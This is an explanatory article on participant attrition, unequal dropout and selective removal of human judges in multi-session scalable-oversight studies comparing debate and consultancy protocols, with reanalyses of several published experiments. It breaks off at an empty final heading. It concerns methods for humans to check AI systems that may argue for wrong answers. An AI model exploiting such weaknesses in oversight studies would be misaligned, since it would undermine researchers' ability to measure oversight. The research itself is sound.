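# Attrition and unequal dropout in multi-session studies of human oversight of AI

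## What counts as losing a judge from an oversight study?

Attrition is the loss of participants, or of their outcome data, after they have enrolled in a study. In studies of human oversight of AI, people spend hours or weeks deciding whether an AI system's answers are right, and some of them stop before the end. If those who stop would have been less accurate than those who carry on, the accuracy that researchers report will be higher than the whole recruited group's would have been.

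### What an oversight study measures

An oversight study is an experiment on how well people can check the work of an AI system. A judge is a participant who decides whether the system's answer or argument is correct, and an oversight protocol is the procedure that helps the judge reach a verdict. The main result is usually accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right. Many researchers also ask for a probability with each verdict so they can check calibration. A well-calibrated judge is right about 80% of the time when reporting 80% confidence.

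These experiments address scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that may outperform their supervisors at the task. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) developed an experimental design for it from Ajeya Cotra's earlier proposal of "sandwiching". Researchers pick a task at which the model is more capable than ordinary participants but less capable than experts. The participants try to get reliable answers from the model without expert help, and the researchers then use experts or an answer key to check how often the participants succeeded. The judge has to know less than the system, because a judge who already knows the answer will be right under any protocol, so the result can't be used to evaluate the protocol.

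Researchers can also create the knowledge gap themselves. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) asked questions about science-fiction stories that the judges could not read. General knowledge was almost no use to the judges, whose opening probabilities were between 45% and 55% in 91% of cases.

In debate, two debaters argue for opposing answers before a judge. In the version Michael and colleagues ran, the judge first read the question with two possible answers and gave each a probability. Both debaters, who had read the story, then wrote opening statements without seeing each other's, and could support them with short verified quotations. After every round, the judge revised the probabilities and chose whether to stop. The judge's score was log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is the final probability given to the correct answer and t is the number of times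 the judge asked to continue. A judge who gave the correct answer 80% after continuing twice would score −0.42, while one who stopped at the outset with 50% on each answer would score −1.

Consultancy is the comparison protocol. One adviser argues for a single answer, which in most experiments is wrong half the time, and the judge asks questions to try to draw out the truth. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that this resembles ordinary chatbot use, where a person has one model's answer and must decide whether to accept it. With human advisers, Michael and colleagues found 84% accuracy under debate and 74% under consultancy. With AI advisers, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found 88% and 78% in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. An error of three or four points from lost judges is serious when the effect of interest is about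 ten points.

### Why the studies run for weeks

Some oversight studies use each judge only once. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had each human judge evaluate a single debate, so that one debate could not affect how they judged the next. This design removes the risk of losing judges between sessions, but it also rules out studying how they learn. A single verdict is also a very poor measure of a judge's accuracy. For a judge who is right 70% of the time, the standard error of measured accuracy is about 14 percentage points on ten questions and a little under 7 on forty-eight.

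In the second study in *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) set each judge 48 questions, with about twenty minutes of online research for each. This added up to about sixteen hours of research per judge, spread over multiple weeks. Khan and colleagues also prepared their judges before the main experiments. They gave them a week of training on 24 questions, showing the correct answer after each, and then a week of testing on 24 harder questions without showing the answers. They dropped the people who agreed least with the other judges or wrote poor explanations, and had the rest play a calibration game for an hour or two. Michael and colleagues revealed the right answer after every debate so that judges could learn from their mistakes.

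A session is one scheduled sitting, in which a judge usually decides several questions. A completer is a judge who finishes every planned session. An arm is a group to which researchers randomly assign judges, for example one for debate and another for consultancy. Random assignment makes the arms alike on average in ability, patience and everything else, so researchers can attribute a difference in accuracy to the protocol. Khan and colleagues had no separate arms, since every judge worked under every protocol in a comparison.

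### One cohort from recruitment to the last session

Consider an invented study with six weekly sessions of ten questions, a debate arm and a consultancy arm. It attracts 150 applicants.

| Stage | People lost | People left | Effect on the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed screening | 30 | 120 enrolled | Changes the population studied |
| No-show before random assignment | 20 | 100 (50 per arm) | Changes the population studied |
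| No-show after random assignment | 4 debate, 6 consultancy | 46 and 44 | Can undo random assignment if judges know their arm |
| Dropout between sessions one and six | 5 debate, 11 consultancy | 41 and 33 | Can undo random assignment |
| Skipped questions | No judges, some verdicts | 41 and 33 | Can undo random assignment for the verdicts that remain |
| Removal by the researchers | 1 debate, 3 consultancy | 40 and 30 | Depends on the ground for removal |

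The thirty people who fail screening never enrol, so they do not count as attrition. A no-show is an enrolled judge who never starts the first session, and the twenty no-shows here drop out before anyone is assigned to an arm. Neither group can make the arms differ, but losing them does change whom the results describe. Recchia and colleagues, for instance, recruited participants for their second study from freelancers who had already done a miniature version of the task promptly and cooperatively, and less cooperative people might judge differently.

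Lo, Renshon and Bassan-Nygate (2023), in *A Practical Guide to Dealing with Attrition in Political Science Experiments*, distinguish losses before treatment from losses after it, where treatment begins when participants encounter whatever their arm provides. Earlier losses limit how widely the results apply, while later ones threaten the comparison between arms. The ten no-shows after random assignment are therefore a doubtful case. If nobody told the judges which arm they were in, those ten cannot have been reacting to it, and the split of four and six is luck. If the invitation to the consultancy arm said that an adviser might lie, some judges may have stayed away for that reason, and that arm would start with fewer people who are put off by the prospect.

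Judges who drop out have already experienced the protocol and may leave because of it. The judges in Michael and colleagues' experiment agreed that consultancies with human advisers felt considerably harder to judge than debates, so a study could plausibly lose eleven judges from its consultancy arm and five from its debate arm. The judges who remain in each arm would then no longer be a random half of the original hundred.

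Skipped questions are easier to overlook because the judge is still recorded as completing the study. If a judge answers 50 of the 60 questions, gets 40 right, and skips ten on which a guess would have been right half the time, recorded accuracy is 80% instead of the 75% it would have been on the full set. If consultancy leads judges to skip more of the hard questions than debate does, accuracy in the two arms is also measured on different sets of questions.

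Lo and colleagues distinguish deliberate screening by researchers from attrition, which they treat as loss the researcher did not intend. For the comparison between arms, though, it matters little who made the decision and much more whether the protocol could have influenced the reason for removal. Excluding people based on a reading test taken before random assignment is safe, but requiring a minimum working time is riskier. In their first study, which took a single sitting, Recchia and colleagues excluded participants who averaged under two minutes a question, and one group had two extra arguments to read. A hasty participant could in principle have fallen below the limit in one group and cleared it in the other. They enrolled replacements, which restores the number of participants but not the balance between groups that the rule may have disturbed.

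Removing participants can affect a study's results even when the study has no separate arms. Bowman and colleagues left out two of their ten participants for scoring far above the others without the model's help, and acknowledged "a real but unavoidable selection effect". Every participant worked both with and without the model, so the removal changed the population but could not unbalance any arms. Selection between phases is more of a problem when each phase uses a different protocol. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) chose its debate judges from the consultancy pool, favouring those who engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. Comparing all consultancy verdicts with all debate verdicts would therefore mix the effect of the protocol with the effect of selecting the judges.

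An attrition rate is of little use without its denominator. The invented study ends with 70 judges, so its attrition rate is 42% of the 120 who enrolled, 30% of the 100 whom the researchers assigned to an arm, or 22% of the 90 who started the first session.

### How many leave, from which arm, and how able they were

The overall attrition rate is the share of assigned judges who were lost, 30% in this example. It does not by itself establish bias. If the 30 lost judges would have been right as often as the 70 who stayed, losing them leaves average accuracy unchanged but makes the estimate less precise, increasing its standard error by about a fifth.

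Differential attrition means that the rate of loss, or the kind of person lost, differs between arms. The debate arm lost 10 of 50 judges (20%), and the consultancy arm lost 20 of 50 (40%). Overall attrition can be high without such a gap. The World Bank blog Development Impact summarised a review of field experiments in economics in which 43% had attrition above 15%, while 64% had a difference between arms of less than two percentage points.

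Equal dropout rates do not guarantee comparable groups either. If each arm loses ten judges, but debate drives away slow readers and consultancy drives away people who dislike asking questions, the remaining groups will differ. Some judges would finish only under debate, and others only under consultancy. *Correcting Attrition Bias using Changes-in-Changes* (2022) states formally that equal rates do not ensure that responding is unrelated to treatment when "monotonicity" fails, meaning that an arm makes some people more likely to stay and others less likely.

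Selective retention means that whether a judge stays in the study is related to how well they perform. Suppose five of ten judges are right 80% of the time and the other five 60%, for an average of 70%. If three of the weaker five leave, the average of the remaining seven is about 74%, although no judge has improved. Treating that 74% as the accuracy of the original ten is survivorship bias, the error of assuming that those who remain represent those who began. This bias can occur without any difference between arms, even in a study with only one group.

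### Three classes of missing data

Whether missing data harms a study depends on why it is missing. Statisticians distinguish three classes of missing data. To illustrate them, suppose a judge named Ines finishes three sessions but has no result for the fourth. Let Y be the accuracy she would have had in that session, and let X be everything the researchers have recorded about her, including her study arm and earlier scores.

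A judge's result is missing completely at random if the chance that it is missing depends on neither X nor Y. An example would be a server fault that wipes the files of a randomly chosen group of judges. The remaining judges are then a smaller random sample of the original ones. Lo and colleagues give the example of a smoke alarm that empties a laboratory, and consider heavy attrition of this kind possible but rare.

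Missing at random, despite its name, is a weaker assumption that allows the chance of a missing result to depend on X, but not on Y once X is known: P(missing | X, Y) = P(missing | X). Suppose judges who scored below 60% in session three are twice as likely to leave, and Ines was a low scorer who left. The assumption holds if, among judges with the same record, those who left would have done as well in session four as those who stayed. The average score of the judges who stayed is still too high, but researchers can use the low scorers among them to estimate how Ines would have done.

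Ines's result is missing not at random if the chance that it is missing depends on Y even after accounting for X. For example, she may have scored well for three weeks, then closed the browser in the fourth because she could no longer follow the arguments. The results of judges who had identical records but stayed would then overstate how well she would have done.

Researchers cannot tell from the recorded data which of the last two cases applies, because that depends on the missing score. Lo and colleagues make the same point about their own version of the condition, in which outcomes are missing completely at random once researchers account for a set of observed characteristics. Researchers have to assume that this set is sufficient and defend the assumption from expertise and context. Recording a score in every session makes the assumption easier to defend, but researchers have very little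 to work with when a judge leaves before producing any score.

### Judges who stay but stop following the protocol

A judge can also remain in the study but give up on the procedure. In *The Law of Attrition*, Eysenbach (2005) separated two kinds of loss in trials of online health programmes. "Dropout attrition" is the loss of people to follow-up, and "nonusage attrition" is the loss of people who still fill in the questionnaires but no longer use the programme. Six weeks into a trial of MoodGYM, an online programme for depression, researchers could still follow up 74.7% of the people assigned to it, but only 22.5% completed all five modules. Christensen and Mackinnon (2006), in *The Law of Attrition Revisited*, counted this distinction among the three major conceptual advances in Eysenbach's paper.

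The equivalent in an oversight study is a judge who clicks through consultancies without asking anything, or who puts the question to an outside chatbot. Recchia and colleagues forbade generative AI in their second study and required screen recordings of the research, so they had some chance of catching this. The study allowed substitutes, and at least one participant handed the task to somebody else, so a complete set of verdicts may not come from the person who passed the screening.

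Judges who ignore the protocol still provide data, so the arms stay as randomly assigned. But the difference between the arms now measures the effect of being assigned to the protocol rather than the effect of following it. If debate adds ten points for judges who follow it and nothing for those who ignore it, and one judge in five ignores it, the debate arm shows a gain of eight points. Researchers who delete those judges to recover the full ten points create attrition after treatment, which can bias the comparison. An intention-to-treat analysis avoids this by keeping every judge in the assigned arm.

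## How many judges have published oversight studies lost?

Published oversight studies report very little dropout. Researchers have removed many more judges than have left voluntarily, much of the time before or between the phases whose results they published. Losses by arm are even harder to find, partly because few of these studies had arms. Most gave the same judges every protocol, or one protocol after another.

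### Three judges out of seventy

Each judge in Carro and colleagues' 2026 experiment saw a single debate, so there were no later sessions to drop out of. In a study also published in 2026, Recchia and colleagues randomly assigned judges to two arms and had them work for several weeks. The 48 questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Every judge saw an answer written by GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, and knew that most such answers were right (75% were). Judges in the control arm then researched the question online. Judges in the other arm did the same with the help of six questions that GPT-4 had written for checking that answer.

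A simulation had suggested that 106 judges would give a 90% chance of detecting an improvement of four questions in 48. The researchers planned to recruit 70 judges in a first wave and 36 in a second. Three of the first 70 (4%) did not finish, so they enlarged the second wave to 39. The number of judges analysed matches the planned 106 only because the researchers replaced the dropouts, and at least 109 people must have enrolled.

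| Wave | Judges | Accuracy with research questions | Accuracy in control arm | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 67 | 72% | 74% | 0.027 |
| Second | 39 | 75% | 74% | 0.54 |
| Both | 106 | 73% | 74% | 0.19 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the two protocols worked equally well. Recchia and colleagues preregistered the comparison for both waves together, which shows no benefit from the research questions. The split by wave was exploratory, and in the first wave the extra help appears to have done harm.

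The three missing judges are very unlikely to account for the whole first-wave gap between the arms, but their scores could have determined whether it was statistically significant. Recchia and colleagues do not report which arm the three came from, even in the extended version of the paper. Suppose all three came from the arm with research questions, and that 35 judges started there. The 32 who finished averaged 72%, so the other three would have needed to average about 95% to bring the arm level with the control arm. None of the 106 judges reached even 88%. However, a rough calculation from the published p-value and standard deviations suggests that three missing judges averaging 80% would have raised the p-value from 0.027 to about 0.09. The loss of three judges could not have hidden the improvement of eight percentage points that the study was designed to find.

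Losing a judge matters less when judges perform alike, and in this study they nearly did. The standard deviation of accuracy across judges was four percentage points in the control arm and six in the other, while chance alone would produce about six among equally able judges answering 48 equally difficult questions. Many of these judges probably relied on the AI's answers, since their average accuracy was close to the AI's 75% and, on average, they became more confident in its answers after doing their research, even when those answers were wrong.

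A separate group of ten judges worked without AI help. They averaged 73%, about the same as the other judges, but their scores ranged from 50% to 90%. If the two lowest scorers had dropped out, the remaining eight would have averaged about 78%. Dropout can distort results more when a protocol leaves judges to rely on their own skill, because their scores vary more.

The three extra judges in the second wave worked under different terms from the three they replaced, so their results cannot replace those of the judges who left. Everyone earned $17.50 a question. First-wave judges could earn another $100 by summarising their reasoning, while second-wave judges received $20 for studying the instructions and a $15 bonus for correct answers. First-wave judges also had to keep researching for the full twenty minutes even after reaching a conclusion, while second-wave judges did not. Recchia and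 colleagues suggest that these changes may have removed the gap between the arms, but also note that the second wave was smaller and so had less power to detect one.

The main statistical model lost more judges to unanswered questions than the whole study lost to dropout. It adjusted for experience of medicine, law, constructed languages and English, so it left out nine judges who had not answered the questions on these. In this model, judges with the research questions improved slightly less than the control arm (p = 0.010). The researchers found the same pattern when they ran the model without the background variables on all 106 judges, so the missing nine do not explain it.

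### Why the 4% figure is so low

These judges had all finished a miniature version of the task before enrolment, so people likely to give up could already have quit at that stage, when dropouts were not counted.

Recchia and colleagues had trouble keeping participants in an earlier experiment that lacked that kind of preparation. They had planned to recruit people who had already taken a test of logical reasoning on Prolific, a website that supplies paid research participants. They ran a pilot with twenty of them, but attrition among those who had taken the test was "extremely high" (they gave no figure). They then opened the experiment to any Prolific user in the United Kingdom with a good approval record and a suitable computer.

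The researchers also moved the reasoning tests to the end of the session, so they have scores only for people who reached the end. If they had given the tests first, they could have compared the people who later left with those who stayed. Scores on two of the four tests, numeracy and syllogisms, did correlate with accuracy, though weakly (r = 0.25 and 0.15).

That experiment ended with 192 judges, each answering four questions in one sitting with help from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. Judges who only talked to the model were right 69% of the time, compared with 73% for those who first read its arguments for both answers and 75% for the model alone. The researchers do not state how many people they removed and replaced for working too fast or failing comprehension checks. Because they fixed the total of 192 in advance, readers cannot use it to infer how many were removed.

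### A quarter of the judges removed between protocols

Selection had a larger role in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025). The researchers tested whether debate helps people who already hold strong views on a subject, using claims about COVID-19 and equal numbers of judges with mainstream and sceptical beliefs. The sceptics believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective. Each judge gave a first answer, went through three rounds with one or two AI advisers, and then answered again.

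The researchers surveyed 650 people and shortlisted 158 for clear, consistent responses and a balanced mix of backgrounds. They then cut the shortlist to 68 based on completion times and thoroughness. This screening took place before judging began, so it is not attrition.

The 68 judges completed 448 usable consultancy sessions, an average of 6.6 each. Of these judges, 51 also completed 448 usable debate sessions, an average of 8.8 each. The paper's appendix confirms both judge counts. The researchers did not select the other 17 judges for the debates, so a quarter of the judges contributed only to the consultancy result.

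The first answers, which judges gave before any AI adviser had spoken, provide a partial check on how much this selection mattered.

| Judges | Consultancy, before and after | Debate, before and after | Debate's lead before | Debate's lead after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 61.4% → 60.0% | 63.2% → 70.1% | 1.8 points | 10.1 points |
| Mainstream beliefs | 63.4% → 55.9% | 64.2% → 71.1% | 0.8 points | 15.2 points |
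| Sceptical beliefs | 59.3% → 64.3% | 62.0% → 69.0% | 2.7 points | 4.7 points |

Subtracting the difference in first answers reduces debate's overall lead from ten points to a little over eight. The correction is trivial for mainstream judges. For sceptical judges, more than half the final lead existed before the debates began, and even the uncorrected lead of 4.7 points was not statistically significant (p = 0.2). The claim that debate helps both groups more than consultancy does is therefore much weaker for the sceptics.

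This correction may be too small. First answers mainly reflect what a judge already knows or believes about COVID-19, but the researchers selected people for how they engaged with an adviser's arguments, a skill that would show up mostly in the second answers. The 51 judges had also done several consultancies before the debates, so the effect of practice is mixed with the effect of the protocol. Comparing the debates with the same judges' own consultancies would account for the selection but not the practice. The researchers' combined regression partly does this by including a separate term for each participant.

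The researchers also discarded incomplete responses and abnormally short sessions, but they do not report how many under either protocol. A judge who abandoned a consultancy halfway through would disappear from the consultancy data. The assignment of claims doesn't help to recover the number, because each participant was due to receive at most fifteen claims, and that limit doesn't show how many sessions anyone started.

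The researchers also used these judges' 70.1% accuracy in debate as a benchmark for AI judges, which reached 78.5% when given the backgrounds and beliefs of human participants. The human judges had passed several rounds of selection for quality, so an ordinary group of people would probably have been less accurate, and the AI judges' lead would have been larger.

### Earlier practice, 2022 to 2024

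In the first human-judge experiments, researchers added and removed judges during the work. They mostly wanted to find out whether debate could work at all with capable judges, so it made sense to keep the capable ones.

Khan and colleagues recruited 30 judges through Pareto, a platform that finds workers by referral, and kept 21 after a trial period. They avoided selecting judges by accuracy because their protocols are meant for situations in which nobody has an answer key. One of the criteria they used instead was agreement with other judges, which still tends to favour accurate judges. If most people answer most questions correctly, someone who often disagrees with the majority is usually wrong often. The 88% accuracy they found under debate comes from the 70% of recruits who did better on these criteria.

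The 21 judges had five weeks of further trials before the final test, in which each received 47 questions to complete over four weeks. If every judge had answered every question, there would have been 987 judgements. The published total is 953, which is 34 (3.4%) fewer. Twenty judges could have supplied at most 940, so all 21 must have answered some of the test questions. The paper doesn't explain the gap. One judge might have stopped after 13 questions, or most of the judges might have missed one or two, so the 3.4% can't be read as a dropout rate.

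A gap of this size matters more for some results than for others. Khan and colleagues tested a static form of each protocol, in which the judge read a finished transcript, and an interactive form, in which the judge could ask questions. Debate beat consultancy in both forms (p = 0.001 for static, p = 0.048 for interactive). The interactive result is so close to the usual 0.05 threshold that a handful of missing judgements could have moved it above. The test judgements were only about 15% of the 6,476 that the project collected. The published accuracies therefore come from judges with a great deal of practice and may not hold for people in their first week.

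Michael and colleagues' participant pool changed during their experiment, which ran from February to August 2023. The 19 participants, all employed by New York University, took turns as debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates from the university's debating team, six belonged to the research team and one was a master's student. The researchers hired different people in spring and summer as availability changed. They developed consultancy in June and added AI debaters in July, so a student who stopped in May could have judged many debates without seeing a consultancy.

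This study had no fixed arms, so no judge could drop out of one. However, different mixtures of people judged the two protocols, which affects the comparison much as unequal dropout would. People also worked at very different speeds, so some judges count for much more than others in the averages.

The researchers tested whether changes in the pool of judges could explain debate's advantage. They fitted a mixed-effects model, a regression that estimates the protocol's effect along with each judge's skill, both in general and under each protocol. The p-value for debate's ten-point lead over consultancy was 0.04 before this adjustment and 0.0487 after it. The size of the effect barely changed. Converted into percentages, the model's estimates put a typical judge's accuracy at about 86% in debate and 75% in consultancy. Differences in who was judging do not seem to account for the result, although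 the statistical evidence for it is weak with or without the adjustment.

The adjustment accounts for who the judges were but not for when they judged. Consultancies came late in the project, when many participants had months of general experience, which should have helped consultancy. But Michael and colleagues note that by the time they held regular feedback sessions, their participants were already practised at human debates and were still learning how to handle consultants. That would have helped debate. The published figures do not show which effect was larger.

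Judges in this study differed far more in accuracy than those in Recchia and colleagues' main experiment. The two best judges got all 36 of their human debates right, and everyone in the top half was right at least 90% of the time. Those 36 debates were nearly a quarter of the 154 in the main results. Leaving them out would reduce accuracy in debate from 84% to about 79%, a drop of about half the measured difference between debate and consultancy. With so few judges, ordinary changes in students' summer plans could have changed the headline figure substantially.

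The oldest of these studies, by Bowman and colleagues in 2022, excluded two high scorers but otherwise lost almost no data. Recchia and colleagues later obtained the transcripts, and their statistics imply 399 judgements with the model's help on a set of factual exam questions and 398 on a reading comprehension test. A replication had 400 of each. If the original study also planned for 400 of each, only three judgements were missing.

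The reanalysis does give a reason to pay attention to the two excluded people. On the factual questions, participants were right more often when they exchanged fewer messages with the model, and most often when they exchanged none. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people answered from their own knowledge when they could and deferred to the model when they couldn't. If so, people working with the model succeeded partly because of what they already knew, and excluding the two who seemed to know the most would have reduced that effect without removing it.

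### The losses side by side

A dropout rate can be calculated only for the first row of the table. The other rows mainly record researchers' decisions or gaps with unknown causes.

| Study | Recruited | Analysed | Lost or removed | Reported by arm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recchia and colleagues, main study | At least 109, in two waves | 106 | 3 of 70 did not finish the first wave; one model left out 9 more | No |
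| Recchia and colleagues, earlier experiment | Total before exclusions not given | 192 | Hasty or inattentive judges removed and replaced, number not given | No |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | 68, from 650 surveyed | 68 for consultancy, 51 for debate | 17 not chosen for debate; discarded sessions not counted | No random arms; judges counted for each protocol |
| Khan and colleagues | 30 | 21 | 9 removed; 34 of a possible 987 test judgements missing | No separate arms |
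| Michael and colleagues | 19, over seven months | 19 | Membership changed; number of leavers not given | No separate arms |
| Bowman and colleagues | 10 | 8 | 2 removed for high unaided scores | No separate arms |

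## Why do judges leave, and which ones?

No published oversight study appears to have tested whether weak judges are more likely to drop out than strong ones. The recorded dropouts are too few to show a pattern, so the evidence has to come from studies of other tasks, including cognitive testing, fact-checking, forecasting and programming. Some of that evidence suggests that weaker participants leave more often, and some suggests that stronger ones do. People may leave because they are struggling, or because they are capable and have better uses for their time.

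### How many people stay in online studies

Participants can leave an online study just by closing a browser window. Lumsden, Skinner and colleagues (2017), in *Attrition from Web-Based Cognitive Testing*, cite dropout of around 50% in trials of online programmes and around 13% in laboratory studies. In their own study, they asked Prolific participants to take a ten-minute test on each of four consecutive days, and generally paid nothing to anyone who stopped early. Of the 482 people who signed up, 63 never completed a session and 265 completed all four on schedule.

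More people drop out when the gaps between sessions are longer. *Intervals, Incentives, and Individual Habits* randomly assigned 1,798 Prolific users to gaps of one, two or four weeks between five sessions. The share who finished was 80% with one-week gaps and 50% with four-week gaps. Jones (2026), in *How to maximise retention in longitudinal studies*, an article on Prolific's website, reports the same figures as results of the company's tests and adds two examples of high retention. Prolific sells access to these participants, so its examples may show better retention than average. *Attrition in a Longitudinal Online Randomized Controlled Trial with Prospective Homeowners* and *Retention of participants recruited to a multi-year longitudinal study via Prolific* cover longer periods.

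| Source | Schedule | People | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Intervals, Incentives, and Individual Habits* | Five sessions, one week apart | 1,798 across all schedules | 80% |
| *Intervals, Incentives, and Individual Habits* | Five sessions, four weeks apart | As above | 50% |
| Lumsden and colleagues | Four daily sessions | 482 who signed up | 55% |
| Jones | Four weekly sessions | 2,500 | 82% |
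| Jones | Thirty daily sessions | 300 | 90% |
| *Attrition in a Longitudinal Online Randomized Controlled Trial with Prospective Homeowners* | Up to seven surveys, two weeks apart | Over 13,000 | 60% |
| *Retention of participants recruited to a multi-year longitudinal study via Prolific* | Two surveys, about a year apart | 331 who completed the first | 77% |

Reading arguments for hours is much more demanding than taking a survey or a ten-minute test, so judges recruited in the same way might leave at higher rates. A task closer to judging lost far more people. In *The Many Dimensions of Truthfulness* (2021), researchers asked crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, to assess whether statements were true. Of the 681 workers, 29% finished, 52% gave up and 18% failed the quality checks too many times.

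Many people leave before anyone can measure how well they judge. Many of the crowd workers who gave up had completed only the opening questionnaires. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026), where participants also judged claims, 91 people left after random assignment. Of these, 74 had not rated any claims, and most quit while reading the briefing. Prolific hid the demographic details of 86 of the 91, so the researchers could learn very little about who had left.

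### Difficulty and discouragement

Of the reasons judges leave, difficulty is the most likely to remove weaker ones. In *Exploring Microtask Crowdsourcing as a Means of Fault Localization* (2016), crowd workers looked for faults in computer code. Of the 106 who gave a reason for quitting, 69 called the task too difficult, 11 too long and 7 too boring. But people who find a task difficult may be better judges than people who miss the difficulty and answer quickly and wrongly.

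In *Enhancing Cognitive Functions of Older Adults With Software Robot*, a study of a training programme, 28.8% of participants dropped out. They had fewer years of education than those who finished, and some left because they could not do basic arithmetic. Judges who have passed a reading test are unlikely to struggle this much, but a smaller increase in difficulty can still affect dropout. In *Why Combining Text and Visualization Could Improve Bayesian Reasoning* (2023), dropout was 4.0% among people who only had to solve a probability problem and 7.2% among those who also had a second mental task.

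Discouraging feedback might also drive out weaker judges. Michael and colleagues told their judges the right answer after every debate, so anyone on a losing streak would have known it. However, in *On Quitting*, Agarwal, Burghardt and Lerman (2017) studied the records of more than 850,000 players of an online game and found that players tended to stop after an unusually high score. If judges did the same, their last session before leaving would overstate how well they usually judged.

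Quitting was only weakly related to skill in the game. Players who carried on after a drop in score did become more successful, but the way success was measured may explain part of this. Agarwal and colleagues used a player's three best later games, and someone who plays more games has more chances of a high score. The players were also free to stop whenever they liked, whereas a paid judge stands to lose money by quitting.

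### Pay, boredom and other work

When researchers pay a fixed amount per question, slow judges earn less per hour. At $10 a question, a judge who takes fifteen minutes earns $40 an hour and one who takes thirty earns $20. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (2016) describes crowd workers dropping out, or putting in less effort, when a task takes too long for the reward. Such dropout would remove slow judges, including some who may be slow because they check the arguments more carefully. The fixed research time in Recchia and colleagues' first wave limited this problem, but fast judges in the second wave could earn more per hour.

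Strong judges are more likely than weaker ones to leave for better-paid work, since they have more options. It is unclear how much better the pay has to be. Horton, Rand and Zeckhauser (2010), in *The Online Laboratory*, offered online workers a further transcription job at a randomly chosen wage and found that higher wages attracted more work. But in the experiment with five sessions, paying £9 an hour instead of £6 had no significant effect on who finished. A judge with legal or medical training may be able to earn several times as much elsewhere, a much larger gap than that experiment tested.

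Boredom probably depends more on temperament than on skill. Siritzky, Cox and colleagues (2023), in *Standard experimental paradigm designs and data exclusion practices in cognitive psychology*, argue that long, repetitive experiments can put off people who are less conscientious or have more symptoms of ADHD. They call this hidden selection a "shadow" bias. Their data concern attention checks, not dropout. The 33 people who failed the checks averaged 55 on a scale of ADHD symptoms, compared with 44 for the 919 who met every criterion. Those who failed also reported more impulsivity and slightly less conscientiousness.

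Patience probably helps a judge follow a long argument, though this is untested. If it does, losing impatient people would raise the average accuracy of the judges who remain. Enjoyment may affect dropout less than one would expect, since Lumsden and colleagues found no evidence that people who rated a session more highly were more likely to return the next day.

### Refusing to work without AI

Some people now avoid studies that would require them to work without AI. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had this problem when it repeated an experiment on programmers' productivity. In both versions, experienced developers listed tasks from their own projects, and the researchers randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. In the first version, in early 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI. The second began that August with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken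 part in the first.

METR (2026) considers the second set of results unreliable because some developers and tasks were missing from it. More developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it. Some were also less likely to finish a task once they learned they could not use AI for it, and one developer finished none of these tasks.

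If developers hold back the tasks where AI helps most, a study can understate its benefit. Suppose AI saves 10% of the time on six of a developer's tasks and 50% on the other four, an average saving of 26%. If the developer holds back two of those four, the average falls to 20%. As with judges, losing tasks before random assignment only narrows the range of tasks the result describes, but tasks that developers abandon after assignment can bias the comparison.

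Measured task time changed by −18% for returning developers (confidence interval −38% to +9%) and by −4% for new ones (−15% to +9%). METR thinks the true time saving is probably larger. It had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder, but it attributes most of the problem to developers' rising expectations of AI. The missing developers were the most enthusiastic users of AI, not necessarily the best programmers.

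For judges, this problem would arise mainly in studies that include work without AI. For instance, Recchia and colleagues' ban on generative AI could put off people who normally rely on it. The problem is less likely in a comparison of debate with consultancy when both use AI advisers.

Withdrawing AI help partway through may also make people give up. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave some participants an AI assistant for a set of fraction problems, then removed it without warning. These participants skipped 20% of the last three problems, compared with 11% for people who had worked alone throughout. In a larger replication, the figures were 10% and 7%, which was not a significant difference.

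The first experiment also shows how AI can keep weaker people in a study. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems. This removed 43 of the 163 people working alone but only 6 of the 191 with AI, who could ask it for the answers. In the replication, they tested everyone without AI beforehand and used that score instead. The two groups then lost similar shares (12.9% and 11.7%). Researchers who remove judges for low accuracy could have the same problem if one protocol lets weak judges copy a good adviser.

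### Timetables and technical faults

Some reasons for leaving, such as scheduling conflicts, have no obvious connection with skill. In *Longitudinal Loyalty*, Soprano, Roitero and colleagues (2024) surveyed 300 crowd workers about 547 experiences of studies with repeated sessions. Common reasons for leaving or refusing to return included being unavailable for the next session, low pay and needing a particular device. The workers said they had finished 98% of these studies, but the researchers had recruited people with good completion records, so the survey provides little evidence about people who often leave.

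Strict timetables can exclude people who finish slightly late. Another 32 people in the four-day experiment by Lumsden and colleagues completed every session but took five days, so the researchers left them out of the main analysis. Over longer periods, people may leave the platform. Of the 77 people who missed the one-year follow-up on Prolific, 69 were no longer active on the site.

Technical faults that occur at random should remove weak and strong judges at the same rate. In the second experiment in *Just the Facts* (2026), where people discussed conspiracy theories with an AI system, 8 of the 26 dropouts left after the system failed to produce its first message. Voice systems have more points of failure. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), 192 of the 1,082 people who accepted the study never opened it, and 21% of the 870 who passed the first attention check did not finish. The researchers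 attribute most of the dropout to technical difficulties.

Technical faults that look random may still depend on the question. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) used AI models as judges, and the researchers had to discard items when a model's verdict wasn't in a readable format. The panel was closely divided on 31.1% of the discarded items, compared with 3.7% of those kept. Ignoring this difference would have overstated the main effect by about 13 percentage points. Human judges don't make these formatting errors, but a time limit that cuts off long sessions could similarly remove the questions they find hardest.

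### Do better performers stay longer?

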